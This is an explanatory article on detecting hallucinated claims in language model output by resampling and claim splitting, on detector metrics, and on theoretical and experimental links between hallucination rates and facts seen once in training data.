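# Detecting factual claims that a language model asserts only once

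## What it means for a claim to appear only once

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Much of this text is accurate, but some of it consists of hallucinations, which are plausible false statements presented as fact. A hallucinated date or book title reads just like a real one, but it often changes when someone asks the model the same question again. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

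Those dates each appeared once, and all were false. Several detection methods generalise from cases like this and treat an unrepeated claim as possibly fabricated. The reliability of that inference depends on where the checker looks for repetition and how often true claims also go unrepeated.

### A biography and five resamples

For example, a model writes a short biography of Ilse Varnholt, an invented Danish bridge engineer. A checker then draws five resamples, which are further answers from the same model to the same prompt, each generated in a fresh context with randomness switched on. A claim's support count is the number of resamples that state or imply it.

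| Claim in the biography | Support count (of 5) | True or false | What the resamples contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was a civil engineer | 5 | True | All five agree |
| Varnholt came from Odense | 4 | True | One leaves out her home town |
| Varnholt studied in Copenhagen | 5 | False (it was Aarhus) | All five repeat the error |
| Varnholt won a national engineering prize in 1974 | 0 | False (she won none) | Three give other years, two mention no prize |
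| Varnholt kept bees in retirement | 0 | True | None mentions her retirement |

An output singleton is a claim that appears in the answer under test but in none of its resamples. The claims about the prize and the bees are both output singletons. A checker that flags every output singleton catches the invented prize, wrongly flags the claim about the bees, and misses the one about Copenhagen.

A claim can have a count of zero because the resamples contradict one another, as they do about the prize, or because they don't mention the topic, as with the bees. A short biography has room for only some of what the model could state about a person. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes such omissions in biographies by GPT-4. When the researchers regenerated a sentence, one version might describe the person's family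 and the next the person's profession.

The cut-off can also be set above zero. The test suite *aiXamine* (2025) draws ten new biographies for each one it checks and requires at least two of them to agree with a statement.

### Why the answers differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw a less probable token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

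Suppose the model is about to write the year of Varnholt's prize in the biography, and that each year is one token. It assigns probabilities of 0.4 to 1974, 0.3 to 1971, 0.2 to 1968 and 0.1 to 1979. At temperature 1, the software samples from these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, they become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, 1974. Five resamples at temperature 0 would be nearly identical, so every claim in them would look well supported, including the invented prize. Checkers therefore draw their resamples at a higher temperature, commonly 1.

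The spread over four years shows that no single year dominates, but not that all four are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Copenhagen is a consistent error, or repeated error, meaning a false claim that the model gives again in most of its resamples. Real cases are easy to produce. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1, so at least one of those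 wrong answers must have come up five times or more.

### Splitting a text into claims

A whole biography will almost never recur word for word, so a checker has to count a smaller unit. This is usually the claim, or atomic claim, which is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. The checker splits the answer into claims and tests whether each resample entails each claim, meaning that if the resample is true, the claim must be true too. A trained classifier or a second language model makes that judgement.

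"Launched on 1 October 1998" entails "launched in 1998", but the year alone does not entail the full date. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, about the start of a television service, the procedure required each answer to entail the other. It therefore treated the year and the full date as different answers and marked a correct reply as a probable confabulation.

Splitting a sentence into claims changes the support count. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do the splitting. The model's instructions include an example sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, which yields eight claims: his date of birth, that he is retired, that he is American, that he was an astronaut, that he was a test pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held that post on Apollo 11,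 and that he held it on Apollo 11 in 1969. Suppose that five resamples agree with the sentence on everything but the date of birth, which is different every time. The whole sentence then has a support count of zero, but after splitting, seven claims have a count of five and only the date has a count of zero, so only the date looks suspect. Each of the last three claims also includes the one before it, so a resample that left out the mission would fail to support two of them.

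Splitting a statement into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This divides into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Support for claims this basic can be found almost anywhere.

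Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, first drops content that can't be verified, such as opinion and advice, then sets aside sentences that remain ambiguous even in context, and finally splits the rest into claims that stand on their own. They compared it with three other methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and the number of claims extracted ranged from 7,420 to 27,717. Much of that gap arises because the methods differ in what they count as a claim. The method that extracted the most claims excluded under 3% of the sentences that human annotators had judged to contain nothing verifiable. The method that extracted the fewest excluded 98% of them, but it also excluded about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim.

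Careless splitting can also create a false second mention. If a sentence describes a man named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy, an extractor might keep only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A page about a building architect with the same name would then appear to confirm that claim.

The unit also affects how accurate a model looks. Bouchard and colleagues collected biographies from five models, with about five sentences and 22 to 24 claims per answer. Checked against Wikipedia, 65% to 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model, but only 35% to 53% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence incorrect. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), factuality scores in general shift with the number of claims that the splitter produces. Whether finer splitting makes the checking itself more accurate seems to depend on the material.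 *CREDENCE* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 percentage points on dense scientific assertions, which often combine two or three facts in a sentence, but only 0.2 points on a benchmark whose claims were already simple.

### Four places to look for a second mention

So far, a second mention has meant one by the same model. A checker can also look elsewhere, and "only once" means something different in each place.

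A training singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the examples of dates in an obituary that ran in one newspaper and details from the notes of a town meeting, whereas the capitals of countries appear many times. The singleton rate is the number of training singletons divided by the number of training examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) relates this rate to how often a model will hallucinate about arbitrary facts like these. Appearing only once does not make a fact doubtful; the dates in obituaries, for example, are mostly correct.

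Resampling identifies output singletons, which are claims that appear in only one of the sampled answers. Being a singleton reflects the model's probabilities and does not directly show whether the claim is true. It also depends on the number of draws, since a claim absent from five resamples may appear in the sixth. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten resamples per question and found roughly three times as many distinct claims across them as in a single answer, so any one answer omits many claims that the same model makes elsewhere.

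A claim is single-source if only one independent outside document supports it. Ten websites that carry the same agency report count as one source. The number of sources found also depends on how thorough the search is. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their claims with two search procedures from earlier work. One ran five queries and kept the top three results of each, and the other ran a single query and kept three results. The same claim could easily have several sources under the first procedure and only one under the second.

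The last place is the conversation in which the claim occurs. A claim appears only once there if it is not in any user message, any document the user supplied, or any other turn by the model. Repetition by the model is weaker evidence here than in a resample, because the model's earlier statement is still in its context.

Varnholt's biography shows why training singletons and output singletons, which are easily confused, should be distinguished. Suppose the beekeeping claim comes from a single obituary. It is then a training singleton, an output singleton and a single-source claim, and it is true. The claim about the 1974 prize is also an output singleton, but it appears in no training document. A fact stated once in the training data is usually true, whereas a claim made in only one of many sampled answers is often false, in many cases because the model had nothing in its training data to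 copy.

### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each claim a score for how suspect it is. With resampling, a claim with a lower support count is more suspect. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

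Varnholt's biography has two false claims and three true ones, which makes six pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim about the prize, with a count of 0, ranks as more suspect than the true claims about her profession and her home town and ties with the one about the bees, so it scores 2.5 out of 3. The false claim about Copenhagen, with a count of 5, ties with the one about her profession and ranks as less suspect than the other two, so it scores 0.5 out of 3. The total is 3 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Without the repeated error about Copenhagen, the AUROC would have been 0.83.

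The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is based on precision, the share of the claims flagged by a detector that are false. With claims ranked from most to least suspect, the AUPRC is the average of the precisions measured at each false claim. If a list of ten holds three false claims, in places 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72.

An AUPRC of 0.72 should be judged against the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are false. In a long list of claims in random order, about that share of the flagged claims will be false at any cutoff, so guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate. A score of 0.72 is therefore strong when 30% of claims are false, but barely better than guessing when 70% are.

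This matters when reading the literature because an influential early test set had a very high base rate. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which introduced a widely used resampling check, used 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly false, so random guessing on that set gives an AUPRC of 0.73. A detector that scores 0.8 has gained 0.07 of the remaining 0.27, or about a quarter of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. With a base rate of 10%, the same 0.8 would close more than three quarters of the gap.

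The choice of which class to look for has a similar effect. On the same sentences, scores built from GPT-3's own token probabilities reached an AUPRC of 0.83 for finding the false ones and 0.54 for finding the true ones. Guessing would score 0.73 and 0.27 respectively, so despite the gap between the two results, each covers a little over a third of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of claims that are false, so it is safer for comparing detectors across data sets. But it does not measure how often a flag is correct, which a user would want to know. If a detector flags 70% of false claims and 20% of true ones, about nine in ten of its flags would be correct on Manakul and colleagues' set, where 73% of the items are false. Farquhar and colleagues found that 45 of the 150 claims in their GPT-4 biographies were false, and at that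 base rate of 30%, six in ten flags would be correct. At a base rate of 10%, fewer than three in ten would be. So as models make fewer errors, a larger share of the flags from a detector of unchanged quality will be false alarms.

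## What the proofs say about facts stated once in training data

The number of training singletons gives an estimate of how much the training data left out. Several proofs use that estimate to set a minimum rate at which certain models will state falsehoods. The estimate dates from the Second World War, and a sample of ten is enough to derive it.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a researcher draws ten birthday notices at random from a large newspaper archive, putting each one back before drawing the next. Three are about Ana, two about Bo, two about Cleo, and one each about Dev, Eli and Fay. In statistics, the probability that the next notice is about someone new is called the missing mass. It equals the share of notices in the archive that are about people who did not appear in the sample.

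Plain frequencies give the wrong answer because they leave nothing for anyone other than the six people in the sample. Ana has 3/10 of the notices, Bo has 2/10, and so on, and the six shares add up to 1. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, warned that a species' share of a sample poorly estimates its share of the population when the species has turned up only a few times.

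The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of draws that are singletons. Dev, Eli and Fay each have only one of the ten notices, so the estimate is 3/10. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. We can set one notice aside and treat it as the next draw. If it is Dev's, the person is new, but if it is one of Ana's, she is not, because two more of her notices remain among the other nine. Repeating this for all ten notices produces a new person three times. Every notice came from the archive in the same way, so each is a fair stand-in for a tenth draw after nine.

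On average, then, the estimate equals the missing mass of a sample of nine notices. It is slightly too high for the full ten, because a tenth notice can reduce the missing mass but never increase it. McAllester and Schapire prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the average excess is at most 1/N for a sample of N draws. Random variation between samples matters more than this excess. With a million draws, the estimate has at least a 99% chance of lying within about 0.006 of the true missing mass, but for ten draws the same guarantee is too loose to be useful.

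Alan Turing devised the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. According to McAllester and Schapire, part of the key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book. Operators tended to open the book at the same places, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that they had already used the current sequence.

The researcher already has notices for Dev, Eli and Fay, so they are not missing from the sample. They only help to estimate how often the archive mentions people the sample missed.

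### A minimum rate for calibrated models

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala apply this estimate to language models. They consider arbitrary pieces of information, which they call factoids, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. Nobody can work out such a detail from other facts.

The proofs assume a setting as favourable to the model as possible. The training data consist of n documents drawn independently from a source that never changes. Each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid is true. The model generates text without a prompt, so misleading questions cannot cause errors. Two further assumptions make the unseen facts hard to guess. False factoids must vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data must give no clue about which unseen factoids are true or how common they are.

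The result is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. To extend this to text, Kalai and Vempala group all the factoids that a model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability in the model as in the source.

Suppose a source contains three true statements, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C doesn't appear in the training data. Statement D is false, so its probability in the source is 0. A model that can't distinguish C from D might generate A and B at the right rates and give C and D 0.1 each. This model is calibrated, since C and D have a combined probability of 0.2 in both the model and the source, but it states a falsehood 10% of the time. If there were 99 false statements like D and the model split the 0.2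 evenly among them and C, it would state a falsehood 19.8% of the time.

The model could avoid falsehoods by generating only A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But then the total probability of C and D would be 0 in the model and 0.2 in the source, so the model would no longer be calibrated. Its miscalibration by Kalai and Vempala's measure would be 0.2, the same as the missing mass.

Their bound has the same structure. With at least 99% probability, whatever the model's design or training method:

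hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, about half of the statements a calibrated model generates about lunches will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models cannot be much higher in general. They describe a nearly calibrated model that recites facts from the training data and otherwise picks unseen factoids at random. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

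Because of the factor of 300, the bound is useful only for facts with a huge number of false alternatives. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term containing that factor would be 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound would be trivial for any realistic singleton rate.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues removed that limit in 2025 and added questions and abstentions, two features of real use. The result is Theorem 3 in the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026.

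The theorem concerns the arbitrary-facts model. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates of a year. One of these is chosen at random as the correct answer, independently of all other questions. Each time a question appears in the source, it comes with either its correct answer or "I don't know", never a wrong answer. The proportions of these two responses can differ from question to question. Some questions, such as those about celebrities' birthdays, can be far more common than others.

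A training singleton is now a question answered exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is still the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, including abstentions. If the ten birthday notices were a training set, sr would be 3/10. Adding ten examples of "I don't know" would lower it to 3/20.

With at least 99% probability, any model trained on N examples satisfies

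err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The remaining symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, when questions arrive as often as they do in the source. An abstention is not an error.
- min|E| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. For birthdays it is 364.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N.
- δ is the miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E|. δ is the gap between their total probability in the model and their total probability in the source.

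The other half of Theorem 3 shows that the minimum is close to the best possible. The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data. When it meets a question that the data never answered, it abstains as often as the source does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With at least 99% probability, its error rate is at most

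sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The small subtraction allows for lucky guesses, which for birthdays come up once in 365 tries.

Suppose sr is 0.20 in a training set of birthdays, and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is 0. The term 2/364 is about 0.005. With a million examples, the term with the logarithm is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.118. Subtracting both terms from 0.20 leaves a minimum error rate of about 0.08. With 100 million examples, the logarithm term shrinks to about 0.015 and the minimum rises to about 0.18.

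| Training examples (N) | Minimum error rate of any calibrated model | Maximum error rate of the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None (the formula gives a negative number) | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The table holds sr at 0.20 throughout, so a larger N makes the estimate more certain without causing more errors. Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula approaches this 20% as N becomes very large.

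The proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier receives a question with a proposed answer, which is a valid answer from the source half the time and a random wrong answer the other half. It accepts the answer if the language model gives it a probability above 1/364. If the training data never gave a person's birthday, the correct date is unrelated to anything the model learned, so it can be treated as drawn at random after training. If the classifier accepts a share q of the 365 dates, it wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and wrongly accepts, on average, a share q of the false ones. These error rates average 1/2 for any q, so the classifier does no better than chance on unseen birthdays. Its overall error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass.

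The last step shows that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the classifier's. If the classifier accepts a false date, the model must generate that date with a probability above 1/364, but the date makes up only half of 1/364 of the classifier's test for that person. If the classifier rejects a true date, the model gives that date too little probability. In a calibrated model, the total probability of low-probability answers is still correct, so the shortfall must go to other low-probability answers, almost all of which are wrong. The only valid ones are the correct date and "I don't know", which can have a probability of at most 1/364 each, and this gives the term 2/min|E|. If the classifier's error rate is at least half the missing mass, the model's is therefore at least about the full missing mass, which sr estimates.

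### The errors fall on facts that never appeared

The proof of this theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, so every fact that appears in them only once is true. The memorising algorithm gives Dev's birthday, which it saw once, as reliably as Ana's, which it saw three times. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays it never saw. If Gus is one of them, it picks a date for him at random. The theorem is therefore not a warning about facts that appear once in the training data, though it is easy to misread as one.

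In the proof, errors come from facts that never appear in the training data. Facts that appear once only help to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that never appeared. Real models don't memorise perfectly, and they may recall a fact that appeared once less reliably than one that appeared a hundred times. Whether they do is a question for experiments, since the theorem does not depend on it.

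The theorem also gives only an overall error rate, which can't show that any particular claim is false. Suppose a calibrated model has learned from 100 million birthday examples with a singleton rate of 0.20, and it states that Fay was born on 9 May. At least 18% of the model's answers about birthdays are wrong, but this figure doesn't distinguish between its answers about Fay, Gus and Ana. To assess the claim about Fay, a checker needs evidence about her, such as whether the training data mention her.

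Asking again can sometimes supply that evidence. If the source contains no abstentions, the memorising algorithm will give Fay's date every time but pick a date for Gus afresh on each attempt. Five resamples would all differ from its first answer about Gus nearly 99% of the time. Gus's false date would then be an output singleton, because his true date was missing from the training data. Fay's true date is a training singleton, but every resample would agree on it. This separation holds for one idealised algorithm, and the theorem does not rule out a real model repeating the same wrong date for Gus.

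### When the assumptions fail

Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. Models usually acquire it in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues explain why by considering adjustments that multiply all of a model's above-threshold probabilities by a common factor and rescale the rest so the total stays at 1. If δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, so training that keeps improving predictions should make δ small.

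A model can predict text well and still rarely hallucinate, though. Kalai and Vempala point out that one could alter a model to output only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behave as before the other 1%. It would then hallucinate less than 1% of the time, and its prediction score would worsen by at most the logarithm of 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But the altered model would be badly calibrated, so the argument depends on pretraining producing models that are calibrated in practice, as well as good at prediction.

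The evidence on this point is indirect. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. But the charts cover only the model's confidence in the options A to D of multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala think measuring calibration over the facts in free text would take too much computation for many models.

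After later training, the theorem may therefore no longer guarantee that a model makes errors, though the model may still make them. Consider two models trained on birthdays from a source without abstentions, where the missing mass is 0.20. One replies "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the person's birthday, and makes no errors. The other always answers 1 January in such cases, and is wrong almost 20% of the time. Both have a δ of about 0.20, which is large enough to reduce the theorem's minimum error rate to zero.

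For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and abstain on everything else. Commercial models that have been through later training differ widely in how often they abstain. The *Nature* paper reports results for two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and got 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 2.6% and got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini gave somewhat fewer correct answers, 16.0% against 20.6%. The paper also tries withholding an answer when a second attempt disagrees with it, which also makes models abstain more.

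Adding abstentions to the training data is not enough by itself. A calibrated model learns how often "I don't know" appears as the answer to each question in the source, which may not match the gaps in the model's knowledge. If half of the source's mentions of Gus's birthday are abstentions, the memorising algorithm will abstain half the time when asked about it and make up a date the other half.

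The theorem also excludes facts that follow from rules. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly state that 17 is less than 252,395 even if no document contains that comparison. Many facts about people are partly predictable too. The biography of the invented Danish engineer Ilse Varnholt could correctly add that she spoke Danish, even if no training document mentioned it. If the data record that someone ate at a restaurant last Tuesday, that person has been there at least once. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for facts that are mildly systematic or that overlap in this way. Such a claim can be absent from the training data and still have a good chance of being true.

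The Good-Turing estimate needs a random sample, but developers usually remove duplicates from their training data. Removing the duplicates from the ten birthday notices would leave six, all singletons, and raise the estimate of the missing mass from 30% to 100%. A singleton rate measured after duplicates are removed can therefore be far too high. Collecting more data may not make singletons disappear. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a few items are very common and a great many are rare, and the share that appears only once often stays about the same as the data set grows.

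Testing how well the relation holds for actual models requires controlled training. According to the *Nature* paper, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate it.

### References are a hard case

A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low hallucination rate, as book and article references show. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a typical title appears on the author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala expect few references to be training singletons, apart perhaps from those published in the last day or so, so the minimum error rate for references should be close to zero. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and in 2023 lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited cases invented by a chatbot.

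For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title. ChatGPT placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek at Harvard in 2005, and Llama at MIT in 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, which was 2001.

This does not contradict the theorem, because a minimum of zero is compatible with any error rate, but these errors need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every reference along with everything else it learns. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to represent titles, less reliable than a database built from the same training data. Neither paper tests these explanations on references.

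Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, show how this kind of failure can happen. They chose each word based only on the previous two. The *Nature* paper gives the example of two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, that both break off at "completely out of". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". In both cases the model chooses the next word based only on "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time, however often the training data contain both sentences.

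Repetition in the training data therefore doesn't ensure that a model will reproduce a fact correctly. A checker who trusted a model's references because most titles appear many times in that data would miss many fabricated references.

### Dropping the calibration condition

The model that always guesses 1 January makes many errors, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is too badly calibrated. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this gap by returning to Kalai and Vempala's setting, which has no questions, and replacing calibration with a simpler property. A model innovates if it can generate a statement that is not in its training data. Its innovation rate is the total probability it gives to such statements.

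Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data are all true. For the converse, suppose that at most K statements are true and that the |U| statements absent from the training data are all equally likely to be true. Each of these then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, so a model that innovates at all hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. This probability is close to 1 because false statements usually far outnumber true ones.

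Das and Srivastava also derive a minimum hallucination rate, which depends on the innovation rate, the share of a model's statements that go beyond its training data. If K/|U| is 1/365, then with at least 95% probability, at least 94.5% of those statements are false. A model with an innovation rate of 0.20 would then hallucinate at least 18.9% of the time, whether or not it was calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making statements that go beyond its data.

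The new bound needs fewer assumptions than the one Kalai and Vempala proved in 2023. They had to assume that unseen facts are equally common on average, and without that assumption their bound becomes vacuous once the number of documents exceeds about |U|/K. The new bound does not depend on the number of documents, so collecting more data can't eliminate hallucinations as long as the model keeps innovating.

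Translating the result back into missing mass weakens it, because the minimum is then divided by K + 1. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 0.20, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a perfectly calibrated model is at most 0.0000002. The singleton rate gives a far stronger bound where Kalai and Vempala's full assumptions hold, so the new result is useful mainly when someone can measure the innovation rate directly.

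Das and Srivastava did this with small models that predict each word from the few words before it. One test repeated a design by Miao and Kearns, with training data sampled from 10,000 records of people's names, birth dates, jobs and other details. The innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They consider this unsurprising, since a new combination of details is very unlikely to match one of the remaining records.

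A second test used 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But a text can read like a review and still be false, so this is weak evidence about factual claims.

The link between innovation and hallucination comes partly from the definitions. The framework counts a statement as true only if it occurs in the source, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct statement that appears nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. A model also innovates when it correctly works out a new sum, so the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true has to exclude facts that follow from rules.

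Within those limits, the result suggests checking arbitrary facts by searching the training data for the claim. Requiring exact wording would be too strict, so Das and Srivastava also tried a looser measure, which counted a statement as new only if a separate language model scored its similarity to every training statement below 0.95. The hallucination rate closely followed this measure too. The main obstacle is that companies rarely release the training data of commercial models. If a model can also look up documents, those documents count as part of its data, and only claims that appear in neither the documents nor the training data are innovations.

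## Experiments that vary how often a fact is seen in training

The theorem does not show how far real models' error rates exceed its minimum, or whether models recall a fact seen once as reliably as one seen a hundred times. Some researchers have studied these questions by writing the training data themselves to control how often each fact occurs. Others have counted how often facts occur in the training data of existing models.

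### Controlling the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments that varied the singleton rate and measured hallucination. ("Monofact" is another word for a training singleton.) They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement was a record from the film database IMDb with an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A bigram model can produce a false statement by joining parts of two records, for instance by following a director's name with the genre and year of another of that director's films.

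To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns gave each true record a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution. The chance that a record gets more than x copies is 1/x^γ, where the experimenter sets γ. If γ is 1, one record in ten gets more than ten copies, but if γ is 3, only one in a thousand does. They then drew 10,000 records at random from the enlarged pool. When γ is low, a few records fill much of the sample and singletons are scarce, but nearly every record in the sample appears only once when γ is high.

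Each trained model generated 10,000 new records, and any record not in the set of true records counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

A hallucination rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton can be consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate in these models. Miao and Kearns treated the inequality as a guide rather than testing it strictly, because the size of each effect varied with the type of model and the data. Their results add evidence that hallucination in these simple models does follow the singleton rate, which the theorem alone does not guarantee because it only sets a minimum.

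Outside an experiment, the true frequencies of facts are unknown, so miscalibration can't be computed exactly. Miao and Kearns therefore prove a version of the bound that uses the training sample instead. It replaces miscalibration with √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the frequencies in the sample and the model's probabilities after statements are grouped by probability. This adds an error term of about 0.027 for 100,000 training examples and 0.085 for 10,000, at 99% confidence and with 200 groups.

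They then further trained four small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models: two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2. The data came from 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The Pareto method produced training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons hallucinated less, learned faster and made fewer mistakes when completing a sentence about a particular person.

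Because the experimenters set the frequencies, these differences have a known cause in the data. But in a set of fixed size, fewer singletons also means fewer different people, so the model has less to memorise. The results can't show how much of the improvement comes from having fewer singletons and how much from having fewer people.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Miao and Kearns also tried adding duplicates to the training data. In one test, they counted 312 of 5,000 film records (about 6%) one extra time. Miscalibration rose, and in some runs hallucination fell by half. The effects were largest at high singleton rates. Repeating every record had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

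The singleton rate of the original sample stays the same because the extra copies are not new draws from the source. The model becomes miscalibrated because it gives the repeated facts more probability than they have in the source.

They trained T5-small, the smallest of the transformers, on a dataset with a singleton rate of 27.65%, and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on sentences about particular people levelled off near its earlier value, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

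The 40% figure does not apply to all four transformers. In both GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design that most chatbots use, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. In the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

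Hallucination in this experiment means errors in biographies that the model writes unprompted. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it produces those more often and facts it has barely learned less often. They warn that this could bias the model towards whatever the developer chose to repeat. Repetition would also do little for a user who asks about someone outside the repeated 5%, which fits the finding that accuracy on prompted sentences barely changed.

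### Unseen claims that turn out to be true

In science, unlike in Kalai and Vempala's setting, the training data often contain evidence about which unseen facts are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the theory to a limited set of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For every false candidate a model proposes from this set, it proposes on average between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true ones. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the model proposes on average between 0.25 and 1 true candidates for every false one.

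Their bounds also relate the total probability of discoveries to the singleton rate. For a calibrated model with plenty of training data, this probability is at most β times the singleton rate. It is at least α times the singleton rate, multiplied by the share of the model's new statements that fall within the plausible set. In this example, if the singleton rate is 0.2 and half of the new statements fall within that set, the probability is between 0.02 and 0.1.

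To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, rather than counting facts in an existing corpus. They used these sets to train two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model had to name a material's exact formula, given its elements, target properties and a description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the other task, the model had to find the single edit that would give a stretch of DNA a specified activity in three cell types.

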